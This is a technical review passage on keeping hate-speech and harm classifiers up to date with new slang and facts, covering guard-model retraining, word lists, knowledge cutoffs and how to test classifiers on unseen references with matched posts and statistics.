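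There is little evidence on how much time or money search takes in practice. Lee and colleagues spent less than $20 on all their GPT-3.5 experiments, which covered several thousand posts. Cui and colleagues recommend SeTox for its efficiency but don't report the time or cost per post.

Storing earlier results would reduce both. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day and the classifier looks up one term for 5% of them, which makes 500,000 searches. If those searches cover only 20,000 different terms, the platform could search once for each term and reuse the result for the rest of the day, cutting the number of searches by 96%.

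It matters whether the platform stores verdicts or definitions. The version of HS-RAG with stored verdicts reuses one when a new post is similar enough to an old one. It did this for 1% of English posts, 28% of French ones and 31% of Arabic ones, and its French score fell from 0.762 to 0.705. Nearly identical posts can need different verdicts. For example, a complaint about kettles may refer to refugees in one post and appliances in another. Reusing a verdict also repeats any mistake in it. Storing the definition instead lets the classifier judge each post afresh, and an expiry date on the definition forces a new search before the meaning has had long to change.

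## Retraining classifiers and updating word lists

Developers can update the information stored in a classifier by retraining a model or adding entries to a word list, whereas a definition in the prompt or a search result leaves the classifier itself unchanged.

### The update cycle

Retraining starts when someone finds a gap, such as a new insult the classifier keeps missing. Moderators then decide what counts as a violation, collect examples and label them. Developers retrain the model, check that it still handles older material, and deploy it. According to *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026), this process typically takes weeks for a system that judges images as well as text.

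*When Rules Fall Short* (2026) reports that imitations of a new video can flood TikTok within a few days. The paper proposes an AI agent that looks for videos the existing labelling rules don't cover and drafts new rules. *VLM as Policy* (2025) presents a video moderation system that adds new violations to its training data and retrains every day.

*Summarize, Judge, Refine* reduces retraining by dividing the work between two models. One describes the content in words, and the other applies the policy to that description, so a policy change only requires retraining the second. A new policy starts with few labelled examples, but a policy model trained without any real violating examples scored within 0.2% of one trained on the full data.

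### How Sangfor finds gaps in its guard model

Sangfor Technologies sells a guard model with 1.7 billion parameters. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how the company automated most of the update cycle. They report six updates in detail. Three dealt with disguised harmful requests, and the other three added new categories of harm: false claims about which country a place belongs to, dangerous safety advice, and help with gambling.

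To find new categories, the system converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how far the conversation lies from the ten most similar training examples:

novelty score = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cosine similarity to each of the ten)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it falls as the meanings they represent diverge. A conversation on an unfamiliar subject therefore gets a high score even if its wording is ordinary.

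The system keeps conversations that score higher than 99% of the training examples. About one conversation in a hundred would pass that threshold even if the traffic looked like the training data, so the system groups similar conversations and alerts staff only when a group reaches 30 conversations. Staff then decide whether the group represents a new harm, a harmless new topic or noise.

The score measures how unfamiliar a post is, not how harmful. It would miss posts that praise the Northern Guard after the group is banned, because they still resemble harmless ones. It could also miss an old word with a new meaning if the rest of the post looks ordinary. In practice, customers report most of the missing categories. Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank that notices gambling requests getting through. They don't report how many gaps the score found.

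### Harmful and harmless examples on the same subject

Once staff confirm a gap, they describe it and supply at least 30 examples. Three large language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmful. For a new category of harm, all the harmless examples cover the same subject as the harmful ones. One harmful example tells people to switch on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas. Its harmless counterpart tells them to open the windows and leave.

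If the harmless examples were about cooking or football, the guard could succeed by flagging every mention of a gas leak. Some fake-news detectors learned a similar shortcut, treating a politician's name as a sign of true or false news. Pairing harmful and harmless examples on the same subject makes the shortcut useless, because the subject no longer predicts the label.

The deployed guard then classifies each new example eight times. The system keeps every example that the guard misclassified at least once or was uncertain about, and some of the easy ones. The table shows why the easy examples matter for the gambling category.

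| New training examples | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the guard before any update) | 42.6% | 17.8% |
| Difficult ones only (2,080) | 89.9% | 8.8% |
| Difficult ones and some easy ones (2,740) | 98.9% | 1.5% |
| All 4,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% |

The last two rows differ by only about nine of the 756 test items, so the main benefit of dropping easy examples is a smaller training set.

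Sangfor trains each new version from the original base model, using all the examples it has kept. It releases the version if F1 reaches 0.95 on the new harm and has not fallen by more than 0.05 on any earlier scenario. Otherwise, the system trains the model further or generates new examples, and after two failures it refers the problem to staff.

### Speed and accuracy of Sangfor's updates

An update takes about 16 hours: two for staff to confirm and describe the gap, five to write examples, three to check them and six to train. Two of the six updates needed an extra training stage, which brings the total to 24 hours. Sangfor's staff used to spend 40 to 90 hours on each gap. Between April and June 2026, the system closed the gaps in 14 of 15 new threat scenarios without staff taking over. The exception involved a language that the example-writing models handle poorly.

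These times leave out the period before anyone notices the gap. The number of gaps closed per month also rose less than one would expect from the hours, from three or four to about seven.

The table gives F1 for the three new harms and the average over six public safety tests.

| Test | Before any update | After the update for that harm | After all six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| False territorial claims | 0.216 | 0.990 | 0.991 |
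| Dangerous safety advice | 0.610 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Help with gambling | 0.524 | 0.986 | 0.982 |
| Six public tests | 0.853 | | 0.868 |

The guard learned to detect the new harms and kept its general ability, although not after every update. On one public test, F1 fell from 0.778 to 0.738 after the gambling update and recovered to 0.770 after the next one.

Sangfor tested its own product here, mostly on items from its own customers' traffic. The harmful items came from cases the guard had let through, so the scores before the updates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary traffic. The set for dangerous advice is also small, with 128 harmful and 56 harmless items. Sangfor has released the test sets, so others can check the results.

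The low starting scores don't seem to come from a lack of general knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter version trained on the same original data scored 0.203 on territorial claims and 0.475 on gambling, slightly below the small model. Both versions probably lacked examples showing that such content counts as harmful, which makes these updates more like new rules than new slang. The facts involved are also stable. For example, a model doesn't need recent news to reject the false claim that the Chinese city of Chongqing is in South Korea.

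Other companies' guard models also did badly. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.009 on territorial claims, but it ran with its standard prompt, which has no category for them. Ming and colleagues didn't test whether adding a definition to the prompt would have fixed this without retraining.

### Forgetting after retraining

Training a model only on new examples can overwrite what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists replaying old examples during training among the main remedies.

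In *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, Senarath and Purohit (2025) measured forgetting in hate speech classifiers. They fine-tuned BERT on posts about one target after another, such as religion, then gender, then race. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the model's best score on each target to its score at the end of the sequence.

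| Training data at each step | News comments | Twitter and Gab | YouTube, Twitter and Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples only | 77 | 46 | 49 |
| New examples and up to 500 stored ones | 16–17 | 31–33 | 34–35 |
| The same, with reworded copies of stored examples | 4 | 1 | 13–14 |

Senarath and Purohit made the reworded copies by replacing words with related ones from Wiktionary. Choosing replacements that fitted the intended sense worked about as well as choosing them at random, so the gain probably came from having more, and more varied, old examples rather than from Wiktionary's definitions.

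The experiment exaggerates the danger for a classifier that only decides whether content is harmful. The tested model also had to name the target, so it was marked wrong if it labelled an attack on women as hateful but named another group.

Sangfor limits forgetting by retraining on all its data at each update, so the training set keeps growing. The first version used about 200,000 records, and each update adds 2,000 to 2,800. At seven updates a month, the set would double in about a year.

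Replaying old examples also preserves labels that should change. Suppose the training data includes the claim that Marta Lind has dropped out of the mayor's race, labelled "harmful". Once she withdraws, every retraining reinforces the wrong answer until someone corrects the label. The same happens with a slur that its targets have reclaimed. Measures of forgetting make this harder to notice because they count every departure from an old label as forgetting.

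### Finding new words from known ones

A word list is much easier to update than a model, but someone still has to find the new words. Ali and colleagues automated part of this search. They started with 749 known hateful words and represented every word in a collection of posts as a list of numbers, based on the words around it. A word became a candidate if its cosine similarity to a known hateful word was at least 0.75. People then checked the candidates and rejected 36%.

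The meaning of a new word can be inferred from its context across many posts. If people write "those" and "disgusting" around a new word as often as they do around an old slur, the new word is probably an insult too. Once the word is on the list, the classifier doesn't have to infer its meaning again for each post.

Three versions of the method produced lists of 1,006, 1,010 and 1,433 words. With the longest list, the reported accuracy of one simple classifier rose from 79% to 85%. The 79% figure can't be right, because the same table shows the classifier catching 74% of hateful posts and passing 62% of normal ones, and overall accuracy has to lie between those two rates. The labelled posts date from 2016 and 2017, so the test doesn't show how well the list keeps up with later slang.

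Ali and colleagues also combined the list with BERT and ran the combined system on 76,378 unlabelled posts from 2021 and 2022. It flagged 65 posts that a commercial service had not flagged, most of them containing newer words such as "karen" and "thot". One was "typical sigma behavior", which many readers would consider harmless. The system also missed 80 posts that the service had flagged, including one that called someone a "halfwit", which was not on the list.

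The method probably works less well for old words with new meanings. In 2016, users of the forum 4chan began writing "Google" in place of a slur for Black people. Ali and colleagues argue that their approach can expose such substitutions, but they didn't test this one. Some versions of the method represent each word with a single set of numbers that averages all its uses, and most uses of "Google" refer to the company. If "Google" were added to the word list, the list would flag every post about the company. The team had to remove "India" from its starting words for a similar reason.

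### Why a word list needs senses and dates

The HALTT lexicon lists each meaning of a word separately. Franzese and colleagues record 117 senses for 19 words, 73 neutral and 44 derogatory. "Snowflake" has six neutral senses, including a crystal of snow and a white-flowered plant, and three derogatory ones, including a person who takes offence too easily. A classifier given this entry can check which sense fits the post.

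Dates would help a classifier estimate how likely each sense of a word is. "Karen" in a post from 2010 is almost certainly someone's name, but in a post from 2020 it may be an insult. Moderators can also use dates to decide when to review an entry. Without them, words stay on a list long after people stop using them as insults. Ali and colleagues leave removing old words to future work.

HALTT supplies only part of this information. It counts "snowflake" 10,836 times in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and 1,923 times in online posts from 2001 to 2024, but doesn't separate the word's senses, so the counts can't show when the insult appeared or how common it is now. Franzese and colleagues also collected dated quotations from Wiktionary, but there were too few to use for selecting words. All 19 words moved from neutral to derogatory, so the lexicon has no examples of reclaimed slurs.

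It is also hard to build such a list automatically. The team asked two Gemini 3 models which words were hateful in the early twentieth century and which are hateful today. Two runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of the words whose status had changed, and runs of different models agreed on about 5%. Combining ten runs of each model gave 23 words. The researchers removed four by hand, including "simp", whose offensive use McGillivray and colleagues had found to be growing.

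### Retraining compared with editing the prompt

A prompt edit can take effect as soon as someone has written and tested it, while even Sangfor's fast cycle takes most of a day. An edit is also easy to reverse.

Editing a written policy still requires the same checks as retraining, because changing one line can affect verdicts on other groups. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system whose developers update it mostly by editing a written list of permitted and forbidden intentions. They use one set of examples to propose a change and a separate set to decide whether to accept it. They keep near-identical examples in the same set so that a change isn't tested on near-copies of the examples used to propose it. *Case as Judge* avoids both retraining and prompt rewriting by adding labelled cases to a library that the classifier consults.

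Retraining becomes more attractive as traffic grows. If a platform adds a 100-word note to the prompt and screens 10 million posts a day, the model has to process a billion extra words daily, although software can reuse some of that work between posts. Sangfor's main training run uses eight graphics processors for about six hours and does not lengthen later prompts. A platform could therefore add a new term to the prompt at once, then move it into the training data if people keep using it.

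A model's knowledge still ages between retrainings. If an update takes d days, the model's newest information is d days old at release and gets older until the next release. If a platform retrains every T days, the average age of that information is d + T/2 days. With weekly retraining and a one-day process, the average is 4.5 days. Cutting the process to half a day would lower it only to 4 days, but retraining daily with the one-day process would lower it to 1.5 days.

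Even daily retraining updates a classifier only on what the new examples cover. Sangfor starts each version from the same base model, so if a government outlaws a group that none of the new examples mention, the retrained classifier still treats the group as legal.

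## How to test a classifier on references it has not seen

After updating a classifier's prompt, search tool or training data, a developer needs to know whether it now handles references it could not have memorised. To test this, the developer can select new references, build matched posts around them and vary how much information the classifier receives. A random sample of recent posts would not be enough, because most recent posts use old words about familiar people.

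### Estimate the model's real cutoff

The developer's stated cutoff is only a rough guide to what a model has seen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) notes that developers don't publish these dates to help others separate training data from test data, and that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past the stated cutoff. The release date is a safer limit, since a model can't have trained on text written after its release. The provider may still add newer facts through the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with each request. Testers should therefore switch off search and read the system prompt if they can.

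A model's knowledge can also become sparse long before its stated cutoff date. To detect this, *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) asks models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025, or about seven for each week. It scores each answer from 0 to 2, orders the scores by event date and uses an algorithm to find the dates at which the average drops sharply.

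The developer's stated cutoff, the cutoff the model gave when asked, and the date its scores dropped often differed. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, these were July 2024, September 2021 and September 2023. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, averaging 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. A term from 2024 is therefore neither clearly seen nor clearly unseen for that model.

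The messages in the Discord study date from October 2023, before GPT-OSS-120B's stated cutoff but after its estimated one. Much of their slang was probably in use earlier, so the model may have seen it in training even if the estimated cutoff is right.

Testers should count refusals separately from wrong answers, because a developer may have trained a model to decline even when it has the information. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the questions after its second drop. It also helps to include older events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), which tests models trained on historical text, points out that failing to recall events after the cutoff means little unless the model can recall events before it.

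With an open model, testers can use the method in *Dated Data* (2024) to estimate the model's effective cutoff for a particular source. They measure the model's perplexity on successive versions of the same document. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better, and the version with the lowest perplexity indicates the effective cutoff for that source. The result for an encyclopedia may not hold for slang from a forum.

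A single cutoff date does not apply to every fact a model knows. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small open models on 18 facts whose answers change regularly, with three phrasings of each question. Some answers were right for the cutoff year, but others were right only for earlier years. Testers should therefore ask the model directly about any fact that a verdict depends on.

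### Date each term and ask the model to explain it

A term may be older than the earliest use a tester can find. Kim and colleagues measured this problem for 200 Korean words by searching up to 1,000 results per source. The first 10 results gave the same earliest use as the full search for 53% of the words, and the first 200 did so for 85%. A shallow search therefore makes many words look newer than they are, so a tester may count a word as unseen when it was in the model's training data.

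One precaution is to repeat the analysis with only terms that appeared at least a year after the cutoff. When Kim and colleagues did this, commercial models could define 10.1% of the words without context, compared with 11.5% of all words from after the cutoff. Dating errors near the cutoff therefore had little effect on their average.

They left out old words with new meanings because it is hard to date when a new sense becomes established. A moderation test has to include them because many coded terms are of this kind. The tester has to search for the earliest post that clearly uses the new sense and treat its date as less certain.

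Dates alone also don't show which terms a model can define. GPT-5.6 Sol could define 57.5% of the Korean words from before its cutoff and 19.5% of those from after it. It had failed to learn or retain many of the older words, and it could probably work out some of the newer ones from their parts. So the tester should also ask the model to explain each term without seeing it in context, and allow it to answer "I don't know".

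A model's score depends partly on how the tester asks. In the Chinese test by Zhao and colleagues, the best model defined 67.7% of the terms but got 81.9% right on tasks such as filling gaps and restoring a disguised phrase, so a model that can't define a term may still recognise its meaning. Scores can also vary by chance. Kim and colleagues ran four models twice with different randomness settings, and the two runs matched on whether a definition was correct for only 79% to 88% of the items.

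A practical rule is to ask the model what a term means five times, with varied wording. The tester can call the term known if at least four answers are right, and unknown if none is right and the model also can't pick the correct definition from a list. Terms in between belong in a separate group.

Some guard models only return "safe" or "unsafe", so they can't explain a term. The tester can ask the base model what the term means instead, although the guard's later training may have changed the information it contains. If a classifier was fine-tuned on labelled posts, the tester should also search those posts for the term to check whether it appeared in training.

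The best test items are terms that appeared after the cutoff and that the model can't explain. Older terms it can't explain are also useful, but they test whether it copes with obscure language rather than new language.

### Collect real posts

Real posts contain the misspellings, jokes and missing context that a classifier meets in use. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) shows one way to sample them. The researchers collected 1.14 billion posts from the social network Bluesky between March and December 2025, along with 11.9 million labels from its moderation service. They then drew four sets of 1,000 posts:

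- random posts, which keep the natural share of harmful material
- posts that Bluesky had labelled, balanced over nine categories of harm
- unlabelled posts that closely resemble the labelled ones, to look for harm that Bluesky missed
- posts from verified organisations, to measure false positives

A random sample is a poor basis for estimating a detection rate. If each label belonged to a different post, about 1% of the posts would have labels, so a sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten labelled posts. Organisations such as charities and newspapers seldom use new slang, so a low false-positive rate on their posts wouldn't show that the classifier doesn't flag harmless slang.

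Each harmful use of a term should be paired with a harmless use of the same term in similar wording, so that a classifier can't succeed by reacting to tone. For example, "I'm so sick of these kettles" can refer to refugees in one thread and to faulty appliances in another. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025) recommends sets like this, which keep the words and change the context, along with sets that express the same harm in different words. The classifier's verdict should change when only the context changes, and stay the same when only the wording does.

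### Replace words and names

Because real posts differ in many ways at once, a tester can isolate the effect of a new word by putting it in place of a familiar one in the same sentence, as Di Bonaventura and colleagues did when they measured label flips. A third version of each sentence, with a different familiar word, provides the control their experiment lacked. Suppose a classifier changes its label on 9% of sentences when a new word replaces a familiar one, and on 6% when another familiar word does. Only about three percentage points would be due to novelty. Someone who uses the slang should check each replacement, because insults seldom have exact synonyms.

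Using invented words ensures that the model has not seen the term before. *WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) contains 496 such test items, adapted from existing puzzles about what a word in a sentence refers to. In one puzzle, councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", and the model must decide who "they" are. *WinoDict* replaces "feared" with "plested" and defines "to plest". The table shows the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B after five solved examples. Guessing would give 50%.

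| Key word | Information about the word | Puzzle set 1 | Puzzle set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original word | None needed | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Invented word | None | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| Invented word | Definition | 78.6% | 68.5% |
| Familiar word with an invented meaning | Definition | 75.6% | 60.4% |

PaLM is long out of date, but the comparisons are still useful. The second row confirms that a model can't solve the puzzles without learning what the word means. The last row suggests that a word's old meaning interferes with its new one, so a moderation test should include familiar words with new meanings as well as invented words.

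An invented word should look like a real one without resembling any particular word. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) generated candidates with a program that imitates the structure of English syllables, then excluded any that were one letter away from a dictionary word, shared its stem or sounded the same. The tester should also search the web for each candidate, because almost every short string of letters already appears somewhere online, as *Iconicity in Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

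Some invented words may sound nastier than others. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025) rotates its invented words to deal with such biases, so that a model can't do well by favouring one of them. A moderation test can include the post "I'm sick of glimmets" twice, once with "glimmet" defined as a refugee and once as a vegetable. Since the post is the same, only the definition can justify a different verdict.

An invented word can show whether a classifier is able to use a definition, but it has no history of real use. Eisenschlos and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might just substitute a word it knows that fits the definition. They tried 20 items based on foreign words with no single English equivalent, such as the Spanish "estrenar", to wear something for the first time. PaLM scored 76%, so it apparently didn't depend on finding a synonym. Many new insults also lack an exact synonym, so a moderation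 test should include some definitions of this kind.

An entity swap can test how a classifier handles references to people, groups and laws. *MemoReason* (2026) replaces familiar names in a document with fictitious ones but keeps the structure, the question and the steps to the answer. Details tied to a name, such as age, nationality and gendered words, have to change too. A moderation tester could take a post that praises a real outlawed group, substitute a fictitious group and state in the prompt that the government has outlawed the fictitious group. If the classifier catches praise for the real group but not for the fictitious one, it was relying on memory.

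A swap removes the old fact, but an outdated fact is still in the model's memory and may interfere with its use of the new one. Testing for this requires real facts that changed after the cutoff, each with one post from before the change and one from after. The classifier must receive the date of each post. It should judge each post three times: with no added fact, with the current fact and with the old fact.

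### Vary the information the classifier receives

The classifier should judge each post several times, starting fresh each time. The instructions and policy stay the same, and only the added information changes. The Discord study used a similar series of levels to compare interpretations.

| Version of the post | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Term hidden | Post alone | What the term itself contributes |
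| Surrounding messages added | Post alone | Use of local context |
| Correct definition or fact added | Post alone | The cost of missing knowledge |
| Search results added | Correct definition added | Losses from finding and reading the information |
| Wrong or outdated definition added | Correct definition added | How far the verdict follows whatever text is supplied |
| Unrelated text of similar length added | Post alone | Distraction |

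The last row is a control. In *WinoDict*, adding a correct definition of a word that PaLM could already interpret lowered the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 93.8% when the definition came after the sentence, and to 85.5% when it came before. Even a correct definition can therefore lower accuracy, and the size of the drop depends on where the definition appears, so its position in the prompt should stay the same throughout a test.

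Kim and colleagues also let three models search the web for words that appeared after the models' cutoffs. The table compares the share of correct definitions with search to the earlier results without it.

| Model | Word alone | One example sentence | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23% | 42% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 42% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 15% | 17% | 52% |

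Search helped all three models more than an example sentence did, including the one that gained almost nothing from the sentence. Of the 46 words that were new to all three models, there were nine that none of them could define after a search. For two of those nine, at least one model gave a correct definition from the example sentence. A test should therefore also include a version with both the context and the search results.

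When the prompt gives a wrong definition, the tester should score posts that contradict it separately from posts that don't. Suppose the prompt defines "glimmet" as a vegetable, but the post complains that glimmets are claiming asylum. A good classifier should detect the conflict and flag the post or send it to a person. If the post only says "there are glimmets on my street", following the definition is reasonable because nothing in the post contradicts it. A classifier that follows the wrong definition in both cases is likely to repeat any mistake in its glossary or search results.

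### A worked example

In an invented example, a tester collects 100 harmful and 100 harmless posts for each combination of term (known or unknown) and context (informative or neutral). The informative contexts have hostile wording, even in the harmless posts, where people complain about things such as broken appliances.

| Terms | Context | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Detection minus false positives |
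|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Informative | 90% | 5% | 85 |
| Known | Neutral | 70% | 5% | 65 |
| Unknown | Informative | 75% | 25% | 50 |
| Unknown | Neutral | 20% | 5% | 15 |

The effect of memory is the difference between results for known and unknown terms in the same kind of context. Measured by detection rate, it is 90 − 75 = 15 percentage points in informative contexts and 70 − 20 = 50 points in neutral ones, so memory matters more when the surrounding words don't help.

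The effect of context is the difference in detection rate between informative and neutral wording for the same kind of term. It is 20 points for known terms (90 − 70) and 55 points for unknown ones (75 − 20). Someone who saw only these detection rates would conclude that the classifier is very good at inferring what unfamiliar words mean.

However, hostile wording also made the classifier flag more harmless posts with unknown terms, 25% instead of 5%. Detection improved partly because the classifier had learned what the terms meant and partly because it had become more likely to flag anything that sounded angry. The last column corrects for this by subtracting the false-positive rate from the detection rate, so a classifier that flagged posts at random would score zero, however many it flagged. By this measure, context adds 50 − 15 = 35 points for unknown terms, which is 20 points less than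 the gain in detection alone.

The correction also changes which source of knowledge looks more important. Averaged over the two rows for each comparison, context slightly leads memory on detection alone, 37.5 points to 32.5. After subtracting false positives, memory leads by 42.5 points to 27.5.

Subtracting the false positive rate from the detection rate gives a percentage point of each equal weight. A platform that automatically deletes flagged posts might give false positives more weight, and one that sends flagged posts to reviewers might give false positives less.

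The unseen terms may still be harder than the seen ones for other reasons, for instance because their parts reveal less about their meaning. Comparing two classifiers helps if each was trained on some terms that the other wasn't. If each does better on the terms it was trained on, the difficulty of the words can't be the whole explanation.

### How many posts a test needs

A score from a small test could easily have come out differently with other posts. For a rate p measured on n independent posts, the approximate 95% margin of error is:

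margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPT-OSS-120B correctly interpreted 58 of the 100 Discord messages when it had the surrounding chat. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/100), or about 10 percentage points, so the data are consistent with a true rate from about 48% to 68%. Halving the margin takes four times as many messages. The formula assumes a random sample, which these messages weren't.

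The formula fails when a score is close to 0% or 100%. GPT-5.6 Sol filled all 22 gaps correctly when Kim and colleagues tested it with words from after its cutoff, so the formula would give a margin of zero. They used the Wilson interval, which here runs from about 85% to 100%.

Differences between rates are less certain than the rates themselves. In the worked example, the 35-point gain from context has a margin of about 15 points, because it combines four measured rates. The 15-point lead of memory over context has a margin of about 16 points. One hundred posts per rate would be enough to show that context helped with unknown terms, but not that memory mattered more.

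These margins are also valid only if the posts are independent. If a test has 20 new terms with ten posts each, a classifier that handles one term incorrectly may get all ten posts about it wrong. The 200 posts then provide much less evidence than posts about 200 different terms would. Adding new terms usually helps more than adding posts about the same ones.

### Comparing verdicts on the same posts

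When a classifier judges the same posts with and without context, the tester should compare its verdicts post by post. McNemar's test ignores every post on which the classifier was right both times or wrong both times. It uses only b, the number of posts that changed from wrong to right, and c, the number that changed from right to wrong:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

If context made no difference, b and c should be about equal, and a result above 3.84 would then occur by chance less than 5% of the time. When only a few verdicts change, an exact version of the test, which treats each change as a coin toss, is more accurate.

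In the Discord study, GPT-OSS-120B's matches rose from 37 to 58 when it was given the surrounding messages, so b − c = 21. Okatsu and colleagues don't report b and c separately, but in the least favourable case the model lost all 37 earlier matches and gained 58 others. Even then, the test statistic is 21²/95 = 4.6, so the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce.

With context, GPT-OSS-20B's matches rose from 33 to 41. If context corrected eight answers and spoiled none, the exact test shows that chance alone would produce a change at least this large less than 1% of the time. If it corrected 20 and spoiled 12, that figure is about 20%. The gain is significant at the usual 5% level only if context spoiled no more than two answers. The published totals don't show how many it spoiled, so test reports should always include both counts, b and c.

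### Keep the share of harmful posts fixed

F1 depends on the share of posts that are harmful, as in the yearly Reddit scores. A tester should therefore either keep that share the same in every group or report detection and false-positive rates instead. In the worked example, where those rates are 75% and 25%, F1 on harmful posts is 0.75 if half the posts are harmful but 0.375 if a tenth are.

### Labels and the people who write them

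A classifier's test score is only reliable if the labels are right. Labels for new slang are often wrong because the annotators may not know it either, like the students in the Discord study. If three annotators all take the slang term "cheese pizza" to mean food, they will agree on the wrong label, so high agreement doesn't show that they understood the post.

Annotators need the definition, the thread and the date, and they should be able to answer "can't tell". People from the community that uses the term are best placed to check the labels. If the tester also wants a human score for comparison, it should come from people who didn't help to write the labels, unlike in the Discord study.

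A tester can collect posts in the first week of a new insult and label them three months later, when its meaning is clearer. The delay avoids a problem with Cui and colleagues' rule, which counts a term as harmful only once the first page of search results shows the harmful sense. That rule would label the earliest attacks harmless if applied on the first day. When the tester runs a search-augmented classifier on these posts, its search must exclude pages published after each post, or it will find explanations that didn't exist when the post appeared.

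Labels can also change with norms or platform rules, so each label should record its date and the version of the policy behind it. When a rule changes, the tester should add a new label and keep the old one. If the classifier's verdicts match the old labels but not the new ones, it may be interpreting the words correctly but applying an outdated standard.

To check whether a classifier follows a new rule, the tester can run the same posts with the old policy in the prompt and then with the new one. *GMP* (2026), a moderation test with changing rules, tested more than 20 language models, all on English text, and found that they struggled to follow rules that contradicted the judgements they had learned in training. The tester should score this kind of error separately from errors caused by a missing definition, because the two need different remedies.

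### Keep the test unseen

Once a tester publishes the items, later models may train on them and score higher without being any better at handling new references. This is called contamination. It is especially damaging here because the test only works if the terms are new to the model, and the published items include each term's definition and label.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes two main defences: keeping the test items private and replacing them regularly. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of grammar and translation, has a public leaderboard but keeps its items private, releasing only samples that aren't part of the real test. Outsiders then can't check the labels or repeat the experiment in full. Items are also hard to keep private when testing commercial classifiers, because the tester has to send every post to the company that runs them.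 A trusted third party could run the test instead, but companies often can't share their models' weights with one.

Private test items also become less reliable as developers reuse them. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) warns that when developers keep trying to improve on the same test, they gradually choose methods that suit it, even if no model ever trains on the items. It recommends checking for contamination and holding some items back for later use.

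Several recent tests include dates or can be updated. Kim and colleagues' Korean collection gives a year of first use for every word, and 237 of its 4,271 words date from 2025 or 2026. Others can rerun their automatic collection program as new text appears. They also describe an English test, NewTerm, that adds 300 dictionary terms a year. Pęzik and colleagues' dated news questions can help test how a classifier handles outdated facts. But these tests mostly cover ordinary words and public events, so a moderation team would still have to find and label harmful uses.

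The Korean program could help with the search. It looks for phrases that introduce a new word, such as "the neologism X", and for strings that are missing from dictionaries and older text. Kim and colleagues adapted it to English, where it accepted 210 terms from Reddit and 160 from news articles. Web checks of 100 terms from each source suggested that 87% had emerged in 2015 or later. A term from 2015 is old for a model with a 2026 cutoff, so each term still needs its own date.

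The newest models are the hardest to test, because few terms are newer than their training cutoffs. Only 53 of the Korean words with a suitable example sentence were new to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its score on them had a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. While a team waits for enough real terms to accumulate, it can add invented words and fictitious groups to the test.

A workable routine is to add new terms every three months and test each new model on the latest set before publishing anything. Older sets remain useful for comparison after publication. If a new model does much better on a published set than on a fresh one of similar difficulty, it has probably learned the published terms or items in training. In that case, only the fresh set measures how the model handles unseen references.
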